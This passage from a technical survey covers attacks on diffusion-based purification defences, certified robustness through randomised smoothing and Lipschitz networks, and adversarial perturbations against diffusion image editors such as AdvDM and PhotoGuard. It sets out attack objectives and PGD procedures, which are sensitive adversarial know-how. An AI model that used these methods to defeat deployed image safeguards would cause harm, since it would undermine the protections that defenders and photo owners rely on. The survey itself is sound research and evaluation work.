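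In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used plain PGD with full gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 noise samples per step. Doubling either number made no real difference.

| Evaluation of DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | How it gets the gradient | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | 46.84% | – |
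| Kang and colleagues | Segment by segment | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues | Full, with recomputation | – | 45.83% |

Li and colleagues' figure is in the last column because they compare it with 71.29%, the original result for the larger classifier. Three ways of improving the gradient gave almost the same number, about 25 points below the original claim.

BPDA exposed many earlier defences but is weak against DiffPure. It replaced the purifier with a function that returns its input, and left DiffPure with 81.40% accuracy, much higher than AutoAttack did. This substitution works for rounding, which barely changes the pixels, but a diffusion purifier redraws much of the fine detail.

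### One purification or several

These tests purified each attacked image once and checked the classifier's answer. Because the noise is random, one trial is a poor measure. If the classifier gets an attacked image right after 90% of purifications, a single trial will usually count it as safe, but someone who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out this risk and counted an image as robust only if the classifier got it right after every one of several purifications.

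Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, used the same rule with ten purifications. They also checked the code behind earlier attacks and found mistakes that had made purifiers look stronger. In some programs, rounding errors made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purification itself. Other programs averaged over too few noise samples or ignored some of the routes by which the input affects the output.

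With these problems fixed, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 17.19% robust accuracy on 256 images, using a WideResNet-70-16 classifier. *DiffHammer* had reported 36.91% for a standard attack under the same counting rule, so the corrections explain part of the fall from about 46%, but not all of it. When Kassis and colleagues checked only a single purification, their corrected attack left 48.05% after ten steps, in line with the earlier results.

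The worst of ten is a fair test for a system that anyone can query repeatedly, such as a spam filter. The defender can respond by purifying each image several times and taking the majority answer. If each purification is right 90% of the time, independently of the rest, a majority of ten is right almost always. With ten votes, DiffPure's robust accuracy under the attack rose to 39.45%, at ten times the computing cost. (Diffusion denoised smoothing also takes votes over noisy copies, and comes with a proof, which this vote lacks.)

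Kassis and colleagues also have a theoretical argument against the assumption, made by supporters of purification, that the denoiser returns a natural image whatever it receives. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attack that follows the gradient through the whole system steers the denoiser's output as well as the classifier's. Nothing forces that output to be natural when an attacker has optimised the input to prevent it. In their proof, they describe the attacker as changing the denoiser's parameters, but this is a mathematical device, and the actual weights stay fixed.

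They conclude that an attack with correct gradients needs no special tricks, and their measurements mostly support this. Under majority voting on CIFAR-10, DiffAttack's additional loss gave exactly the same result against DiffPure as the standard attack. On ImageNet, with a transformer as the classifier, the standard attack was stronger, leaving 32.81% robust accuracy compared with 42.21% for the additional loss.

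The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only to guide the denoising. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through it needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. When Kassis and colleagues included them, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% with majority voting over 128 purifications, and to 2.73% when judged by the worst of the 128.

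### Smooth changes and the TARO claim

Majority voting still leaves DiffPure some robustness within the 8/255 budget. Kassis and colleagues therefore tried a different kind of change. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack learns separate weights for every pixel, along with a direct change to the image. It minimises

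$$\ell(x') + c\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') - 0.05,\;0\big)$$

where ℓ is low when the purified image fools the classifier, and LPIPS is a distance between pictures computed from a network's features, meant to match human judgement. As long as the distance stays below 0.05, the attacker pays no penalty, and no limit applies to any single pixel.

Smooth changes survive the noise better than scattered ones. At t* = 0.1, a shift of 0.06 in one pixel is lost in noise of 0.32. If the same shift covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the noise averages out to about 0.04 over the block, which is smaller than the shift.

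The attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73% with WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with WideResNet-70-16, despite majority voting over 128 purifications. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell to 0% for all three classifiers tested. Putting an adversarially trained classifier after the purifier didn't help, as robust accuracy was still only 0.78%. These figures aren't comparable with the results at 8/255, because the attacker has a different budget. Kassis and colleagues took the LPIPS threshold from earlier work and didn't run a new human study, so the claim that nobody would notice the changes rests on that work and on sample images.

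In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and measured 0% for DiffPure and for a purifier that denoises in one step. They say that their own method withstands it. TARO purifies in a loop. In each round, the program adds a lot of noise to one copy of the current image and a little to another, then denoises both in a single step. The noisier copy gives a coarse estimate u_c, which should have lost most of the perturbation along with the fine detail. The other gives a detailed estimate u_f, which may have kept some of both. The program then moves the image towards

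$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

and starts again. In their tests against ℓ∞ attacks, γ = 1.5 worked best, which goes past the detailed estimate, much as classifier-free guidance goes past the conditional one.

The version they tested against DiffBreak's attack, TARO-2-AA, also uses a model of typical perturbations learned from adversarial examples. It kept 90.10% robust accuracy, but on only 64 images, with three trials and 20 noise samples. That score is so close to the system's clean accuracy, about 93%, that the attack itself needs close examination.

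There are other reasons for caution. TARO-2, the version without the learned model, scored 88.27% at 8/255 in the main test, where the attack approximated the gradient of the loop with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full loop on 128 images, its accuracy fell to 71.09%, though TARO-2-AA kept 87.50%. The second figure is far above the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network, but AutoAttack isn't the hardest test for a randomised defence. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Wesego and Rooshenas did check for gradient masking by removing an operation that blocks part of the gradient, and robust accuracy hardly changed.

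No outside group appears to have tested TARO yet. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked a range of purifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, but not TARO. When other groups tested DiffPure, its robust accuracy was a third lower than reported, so TARO's figures should be treated as provisional.

### Removed or only hidden

Nie and colleagues thought that the added noise washes out the perturbation. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that most of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing which random noise the purifier will use.

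Liu and colleagues compared two purifiers on CIFAR-10. Both add random noise to the image at the start, but only one also adds noise while denoising. They gave the attacker some or all of the random numbers the purifier would use. When the attacker knew only the initial noise, the purifier with no further randomness lost almost all its robustness, while the other kept a large part. When the attacker knew all the random numbers, the second purifier's robustness collapsed too. If the initial noise simply erased perturbations, knowing it in advance should help the attacker much less.

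This is strong evidence that a purifier with fixed noise is fragile. But an attacker who knows the noise can fit a perturbation to it, and a defender can normally draw fresh noise for every image. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary perturbations survive purification. Many evidently don't, since the gradient-free Square Attack left DiffPure at 82.81% accuracy in Kang and colleagues' tests, about six points below its clean accuracy. Purification seems to remove many perturbations made without the purifier's gradient but to fail on those made with it.

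Adding new noise during denoising also helps less than it appeared to in early tests. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they denoised without it. Under Li and colleagues' stronger attack, robust accuracy in a similar comparison was 45.83% with new noise and 41.21% without it, so most of the apparent benefit came from the weakness of the original attack. Without new noise, a single denoising step also did as well as a hundred, with 41.41% robust accuracy, which means the purifier takes much less compute to run and to attack.

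If the denoiser is the weak point, training it on attacked images should help. Li and colleagues' method, ADBM, trains the denoiser to recover the clean image from a noised version of the attacked one. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's, with similar clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues also report gains from training on perturbations. However, the defender then has to choose which attacks to train on, which purification was supposed to make unnecessary.

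Keeping the purifier secret also offers little protection. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations on one public diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, including simple filters, JPEG compression and DiffPure. On images that every system had classified correctly beforehand, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a budget of only 4/255. All the systems used the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so a defender who hides both the purifier and the classifier may do better.

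### The diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model can also classify images by itself, with no separate classifier to protect. The idea, from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023), is to ask which label best helps the denoiser. The program adds noise to the image, has the denoiser estimate that noise once for each label, and picks the label with the smallest average error:

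$$\hat y = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\big\|n - \hat n_\theta(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2$$

When all labels are equally common, choosing the label with the lowest denoising error approximates choosing the most probable label. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a low denoising error means that the model assigns the image a high likelihood given that label. Before classifying, the program also adjusts the image slightly to make it more likely under the model, which is a form of purification.

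Chen, Dong and colleagues reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under adaptive attacks, but the amount of computation is an obstacle. With ten labels and 1,000 noise levels, a full calculation runs the denoiser 10,000 times for one image, and that number grows with the number of labels. Li and colleagues say the method needs thousands of times as much computation as purification, and they doubt that it will scale. The computation needed to classify each image also limits how thoroughly anyone can attack the method, so its robust accuracy is harder to verify than that of an ordinary network.

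### Automating the attacks

Breaking a defence usually takes an expert who reads the paper, finds the masked gradient and writes a new attack. Carlini, Javier Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) to test whether language-model agents can do this on their own. An agent receives a published defence with its original code and must defeat it with adversarial images that stay within the perturbation budget. The benchmark also includes simplified defences with tidy code, like those a student might get as an exercise.

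In results published in 2025, one agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the published defences. Another, based on a stronger language model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the published defences. These scores are more than a year old and a poor guide to current agents. Carlini, Rando and colleagues attributed the gap between exercises and published defences to the difficulty of working with real research code. Such code also contained many of the mistakes that Kassis and colleagues found had made DiffPure look robust.

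## Certified robustness

As the attacks on DiffPure showed, a failed attack does not prove that a classifier is safe. A certificate proves that, for one image, no perturbation up to a stated size in a given norm, called the certified radius, changes the classifier's answer. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only for that image, norm and radius. A certificate for small ℓ2 changes gives no guarantee against a larger change, a rotation or a sticker on the object.

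A certified answer can still be wrong, since the proof only shows that the answer stays the same under small changes to the image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

### Voting over noisy copies

The direct approach is to have a program search a network exhaustively for a harmful perturbation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, too few for ImageNet. Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. It turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g, whose answer is the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

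$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+n)=c\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up, B, to a share p_B. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions of noisy copies overlap heavily, so p_A and p_B can't change much. The proof derives the largest possible change.

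Nothing is known about f except the two shares, so the proof has to allow for the least favourable f that fits them. For label A, this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which has all its other answers on the side towards which the cloud moves. After the shift, A's share is then at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. By the same argument, B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Label A keeps winning as long as the first value exceeds the second, which is true for every perturbation shorter than

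$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Earlier researchers had proved smaller radii for the same method. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a radius larger than R from p_A and p_B alone, because some classifier with the same values would fail just beyond R.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier is linear, so its smoothed version has this worst-case form. The classifier's score for the image (0.5, 0.4) is 0.7, and its weights (3, −2) have length 3.61, so the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is 0.7/3.61 = 0.194 away from the image. Noise with σ = 0.1 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.361, so about 97.4% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat". With only two labels, the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which also gives 0.194. A deep network's boundary is usually not flat, so its smoothed version may be more robust than the certificate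 shows.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A is at least 0.99 and p_B is at most 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. This covers changing any one of a photograph's 150,528 values from 0 to 1. But if the attacker changes all the values equally, it covers moving each by only 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than 1/255. Moving each by 4/255 would take more than five times the certified radius.

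More noise increases σ in the formula but also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Standard classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it by sampling:

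1. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 new copies and counts how often the candidate comes up.
3. It uses the count to compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. It sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if every other vote went to a single rival.
4. If the bound on p_A is above one half, it returns the label and the radius. Otherwise, it abstains.

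The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, that doesn't prove p_A is 1, so the largest radius the program can certify is about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time to certify one ImageNet photograph. Researchers are still trying to make certification faster, for instance in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

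Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, the program took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of ordinary images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions by choosing a perturbation within the certified radius that makes the vote almost even. The proof guarantees that the correct label would still win an infinitely large vote, but the program may not be able to identify the winner from a small sample.

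### A diffusion model in front of the classifier

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy. An alternative is to denoise each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) uses a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser, a method it calls diffusion denoised smoothing. DiffPure works similarly but doesn't estimate p_A, so it provides no certificate.

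Smoothing adds noise to an image at full strength, whereas the forward process of a diffusion model also shrinks the image. To match the two, the program multiplies the noisy copy by √ᾱ_t and chooses the step t at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

If the diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, the range is twice as wide and σ = 0.5 becomes σ = 1. The formula then requires ᾱ_t = 0.5, which the schedule described at the start of this report reaches at about step 260.

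The denoiser runs once and estimates the clean image directly. Running the whole reverse process gives sharper pictures, but the classifier recognises fewer of them, because each step adds new noise and the model may invent detail that belongs to another object. One pass also takes far less compute, which matters when a certificate needs thousands of copies. The new noise seems to do more harm than the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, a standard classifier recognised 35.8% of images after one-step denoising and 53.8% after an 18-step process that added no new noise.

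The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 test images and 10,000 noisy copies of each. The third column has the best earlier result they list for each radius, and the last two give the noise level and clean accuracy of their own system.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier result | Carlini and colleagues | σ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
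| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 0.25 | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 0.5 | 77.1% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 0.5 | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 60.0% |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but their figures show an earlier method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. No single noise level σ achieves all their reported results. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is zero at a radius of 1, because 10,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius above about 0.8. With σ = 1, certified accuracy is only 50.0% at a radius of 0.5.

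Part of the gain comes from the classifier, which was trained on more data than earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, where a classifier with additional training data reached 63.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 55.7% for one without. Fine-tuning on denoised images narrowed the gap considerably, with the two reaching 65.5% and 63.8%.

### Attempts to improve it in 2025

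Denoising is never perfect. If n̂ is the model's estimate of the noise n, the classifier receives

$$\hat x = x+\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,(n-\hat n)$$

so any error in the estimate ends up in the picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to cope with the worst of these errors. For each training image, they drew random noise, changed it by a gradient step to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained the classifier on the result. This is adversarial training applied to the noise instead of the image. They compared it with no fine-tuning and with fine-tuning on ordinary random noise:

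| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius | No fine-tuning | Random noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

The improvement appears at every radius on ImageNet, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so each percentage point is one image. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, worst-case noise helped at larger radii, raising certified accuracy from 42.8% to 46.6% at a radius of 1. At a radius of 0.25 it made no difference, and an older method that trains the classifier without a denoiser was about five points better.

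*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) changes the denoising itself. The method starts from pure noise and pulls the picture towards the submitted image at each step. To keep the certificate valid, it uses mathematics from differential privacy to track how much the image has influenced the result, and stops pulling when that influence reaches a fixed limit.

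They tested 250 ImageNet images and reported certified accuracy only at a radius of zero, which is the share of images the system classifies correctly without abstaining. At σ = 1, the original one-step method scored highest, with 62.0%, and their best variant reached 61.2%. At σ = 1.5 and 2, their method with five votes per noisy sample reached 46.8% and 32.0%, compared with 38.4% and 26.8% for the original. But DensePure, an earlier method with many denoising steps, reached 45.6% and 31.2% with the same number of votes, only three and two fewer images. At these noise levels, a system may benefit from more denoising steps, but there is little evidence that guidance adds much.

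### Networks with a limited slope

A network can also provide certificates without noise or sampling if its output can't change faster than a known rate. A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le K\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. If a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change the label. The two-pixel classifier has a K of 3.61, the length of its weight vector, so its certified radius is 0.7/3.61 = 0.194, the same as with smoothing. With more labels, the program compares the winning label with each rival and keeps the smallest radius.

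Multiplying the constants of all the layers in a deep network gives a valid K, but it is often far too large. If the constant overstates each layer's effect by 10%, the product over 32 layers is 21 times too large and the certified radius is 21 times too small. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances exactly, such as multiplication by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input. Training such layers takes a lot of computation, and for years these networks stayed small.

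Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled Lipschitz-constrained networks up to two billion parameters. Their training method updates each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, which takes little compute to approximate, and corrects the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the training data. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture, the network shifts some of its channels by one position. They prove that, among convolutions that act on one channel at a time, the only ones that preserve all distances are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

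On ImageNet, LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (0.14). A second version, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. Hu and colleagues report gains over earlier Lipschitz networks of 3 points at the smaller radius and 8 at the larger one. However, their comparison includes an earlier network with 86 million parameters that was trained on additional diffusion-generated images and reached 40.7% at the smaller radius, half a point below LipNeXt.

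At a radius of 1, LipNeXt still certifies far fewer ImageNet images than smoothing does, with diffusion denoised smoothing certifying 54.3%. Diffusion denoised smoothing used additional training data, but that can't explain the whole gap, since Cohen and colleagues' 2019 system reached 37% without any. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, while the fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' system certifies 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5.

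Smoothing certificates can be wrong, but the chance of this is easy to reduce. This weakens Hu and colleagues' argument that even a chance below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. With 100,000 noisy copies, cutting the chance from 0.1% to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy barely depended on the allowed chance of error.

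Their complaint about computation is more serious, because smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network for each image and LipNeXt needs one. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100, so each certificate took about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images would take two weeks on one processor. As Hu and colleagues point out, most researchers who use smoothing therefore certify at most 1,000 images, and the two attempts from 2025 used far fewer on ImageNet.

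### Certified and measured accuracy

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certification gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The two can be compared only for the same norm and budget. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This budget allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, so the 65.5% accuracy certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is for a much easier task. When all the values in an image can change at once, a certificate at that radius guarantees protection only against changes of up to about 2.3/255 in each value.

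For the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 0.5, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reported about 85% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, roughly 20 points more than the best certified figure here. A stronger attack may narrow that gap, but part of it probably exists because the proof is conservative, since it must hold for the least favourable classifier.

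## Adversarial images against diffusion generators

An attack on a classifier changes a label's score, but an image given to a diffusion model has no label, so an attacker who wants to spoil the output needs another quantity for projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise or lower. The first methods used either the denoiser's error or the encoder's latent. Both worked on Stable Diffusion, so diffusion models seemed as fragile as classifiers. Later tests traced most of that fragility to the encoder, but this explanation doesn't fit newer editing models well.

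### The denoiser loss and the encoder loss

AdvDM, the method in *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023), attacks the denoiser. Someone who attacks a classifier raises the loss that training lowered, and AdvDM does the same with the training loss of the diffusion model:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\big\|n-\hat n_\theta(z_t,t)\big\|^2,\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,E(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

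The denoiser's weights stay fixed, and only the perturbation δ changes. For a pixel-space model, x + δ takes the place of E(x + δ). The attack averages over random times and noise as expectation over transformation does over camera angles, with a fresh sample at each step:

1. The program encodes the current image, draws a random t and n, and mixes them into z_t.
2. The denoiser estimates the noise, and the program computes the squared error.
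3. The program follows the gradient of this error back through the denoiser and the encoder to the pixels, takes one PGD step and starts again.

Each step runs the denoiser once, whereas a full edit runs it many times. In sample images from the AdvDM paper, an online service that had learned from perturbed Henri Matisse paintings produced pictures full of chaotic textures.

PhotoGuard's encoder attack leaves the denoiser out and pushes the latent towards that of some other picture, such as a plain grey one:

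$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \big\|E(x+\delta)-z_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

PGD now subtracts each step instead of adding it. If the attack succeeds, the photograph looks normal, but the generator works from a latent that resembles that of a grey image. The formula contains no random noise, so the attacker can check the result directly. Each step is also fast. In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) timed both kinds of loss on FLUX.1 Kontext, a recent image editor. A step through the encoder took 0.039 seconds, and one through the denoiser about thirty times as long.

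PhotoGuard also has a diffusion attack, which compares the finished edit with a target picture. Truong and colleagues call it the stronger of PhotoGuard's two attacks. But the attacker has to know the editing process in advance and compute gradients through all its steps, so Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, consider it too computationally demanding for practical use. According to *DIA* (2025), most later methods are based on the encoder and denoiser losses. Mist, for example, adds the two together.

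Xue and colleagues also found that an attacker can spoil edits by lowering the denoiser's error instead of raising it. The edits come out blurred, and the perturbation is harder to see in the protected picture. This suggests that large denoiser errors are not what ruins an edit, since lowering them would then have helped the editor.

### Measuring damage without a label

Researchers usually edit a clean picture and its perturbed copy in the same way, ideally with the same random noise, and compare the results. Common measures include FID, LPIPS and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions. Even edits of clean pictures have an FID above zero, because every edit moves a picture away from the originals, so researchers should compare how much the perturbation raises it.

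Other measures are closer to what the owner of a picture wants to prevent. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests models fine-tuned on someone's face, using a face recogniser to compare the generated faces with the real person. Abdel Magid and colleagues use a vision-language model to judge each edit. An edit counts as successful only if it makes the requested change, preserves the person and the rest of the picture, and has no major visual faults.

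An attack can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. On full-body photographs, the encoder attack lowered the average face similarity between originals and FLUX edits from 0.78 to 0.57, yet 81.8% of the edits succeeded, compared with 81.6% without protection. The attack somewhat helps a person who mainly wants to be harder to recognise in a fake, but it did not make fakes harder to produce.

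### Latent and pixel-space models compared

Until 2024, nearly all attacks on generators targeted latent models. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) used the AdvDM loss to attack three latent and three pixel-space models, with full access to each, and then edited the perturbed pictures with SDEdit. They used ImageNet photographs for the two models trained on ImageNet (DiT and Guided Diffusion), and 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits for the others. The table gives the FID of the edits, where a larger rise means more damage.

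| Model | Type | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel-space | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel-space | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixel-space | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

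The attack on Stable Diffusion did more damage at 4/255 than the attacks on pixel-space models did at 16/255. LPIPS distance from the original pictures followed the same pattern. At 8/255, it rose from 0.20 to 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only from 0.21 to 0.22 for Guided Diffusion. At 16/255, it rose slightly for all three pixel-space models, though some of that increase may come from the perturbation itself remaining in the edited image.

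These were white-box attacks, so poor transfer can't explain why they failed on the pixel-space models. The result for stage II of DeepFloyd IF is weaker evidence than the others because the attack changed only one of the model's two image inputs. Stage II enlarges pictures, using a 64 by 64 pixel version as a guide, and Xue and Chen perturbed the large picture but kept the guide fixed. Guided Diffusion and stage I don't have this second input.

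As with classifiers, a failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and a targeted version of the denoiser loss on pixel-space models. Both failed in the paper's sample images, but all these attacks were designed for latent models.

### Why the encoder is easier to attack

An encoder can turn a small change to the pixels into a large change to the latent. Suppose it computes one latent value as 3x₁ − 2x₂, the same sum as the two-pixel classifier's score. Raising x₁ by 0.01 and lowering x₂ by 0.01 raises the latent value by 0.05, five times the change to either pixel. A real latent value depends on many more pixels. Xue and colleagues measured the changes made by AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist on a common scale and found that the largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the pixels.

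A tenfold increase in the perturbation's size largely cancels the advantage that random noise gives the denoiser. At step 500, the noise is then only five or six times as large as a perturbation that started at 8/255, instead of more than fifty times.

Xue and colleagues also passed perturbed pictures through the encoder and then the decoder, without any denoising. The decoded images showed the same blur, colours or target patterns as the finished edits. The damage therefore happens before the denoiser runs, and the denoiser then works normally on a latent that represents the wrong picture.

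Their faster version of AdvDM supports this explanation. It replaces the full gradient with

$$\nabla_x L \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big(\hat n_\theta(z_t,t)-n\big)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\Big]$$

where λ(t) is a weight for each time step. The formula leaves out how the denoiser's output responds to its input, so the program runs the denoiser forwards but never computes a gradient through it. This halved the time and memory the attack needed without making it weaker. If AdvDM worked by exploiting the denoiser's sensitivity, one would expect the shortcut to do worse.

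The most direct test of the denoiser is to perturb the latent itself, without going through the encoder. Xue and colleagues did this with a budget of 0.5, nearly ten times their pixel budget, and the denoiser's noise estimates still looked reasonable. That is evidence that the denoiser is robust, but it comes from example images, and a reasonable noise estimate doesn't guarantee a good edit. In 2025 Yang and colleagues perturbed latents by up to 16/255 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with DreamBooth. These latents decoded to pictures in an odd style, and the fine-tuned model generated pictures in much the same style, with little further damage. Their budget was far smaller than the shift an encoder can cause, so the test mainly shows how much weaker an attack is without the encoder.

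Xue and Chen attribute the denoiser's robustness to its training on noise of many strengths. This can't be the whole reason, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a classifier on random noise barely helped against FGSM. The fresh noise added when the model runs probably matters more. Like the noise in randomised smoothing, it masks much of the perturbation and is unpredictable to the attacker.

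### Inside a pixel-space denoiser

Yang and colleagues measured how far a perturbation gets inside a pixel-space denoiser. They used a UNet, which shrinks the picture in a series of blocks and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry early results to later blocks. They perturbed 200 photographs of faces with 150 steps of PGD on the denoiser loss. They then fed the clean and perturbed copies through the network at noise steps 1 to 100 and compared the outputs at each of the network's 37 blocks.

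Clean and perturbed copies gave almost the same output in the 18 shrinking blocks and in the middle block. The difference grew large about halfway through the 18 enlarging blocks, then shrank before the final output. The researchers suggest that the perturbation's effect builds up from block to block until the shortcuts bring in outputs from earlier blocks, which the perturbation has hardly changed. They didn't test this by removing the shortcuts. The measurements also cover only low noise levels, while edits often start around step 500.

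### Attacks that do affect pixel-space models

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, showed that a different loss can spoil SDEdit edits made with pixel-space models. Their method, AtkPDM, ignores the denoiser's final error and pushes apart the features that its middle block computes for the clean picture and the perturbed copy. It measures the gap with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions of feature values. For a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution, the distance is

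$$W_2=\sqrt{(\mu-\mu')^2+(\sigma-\sigma')^2}$$

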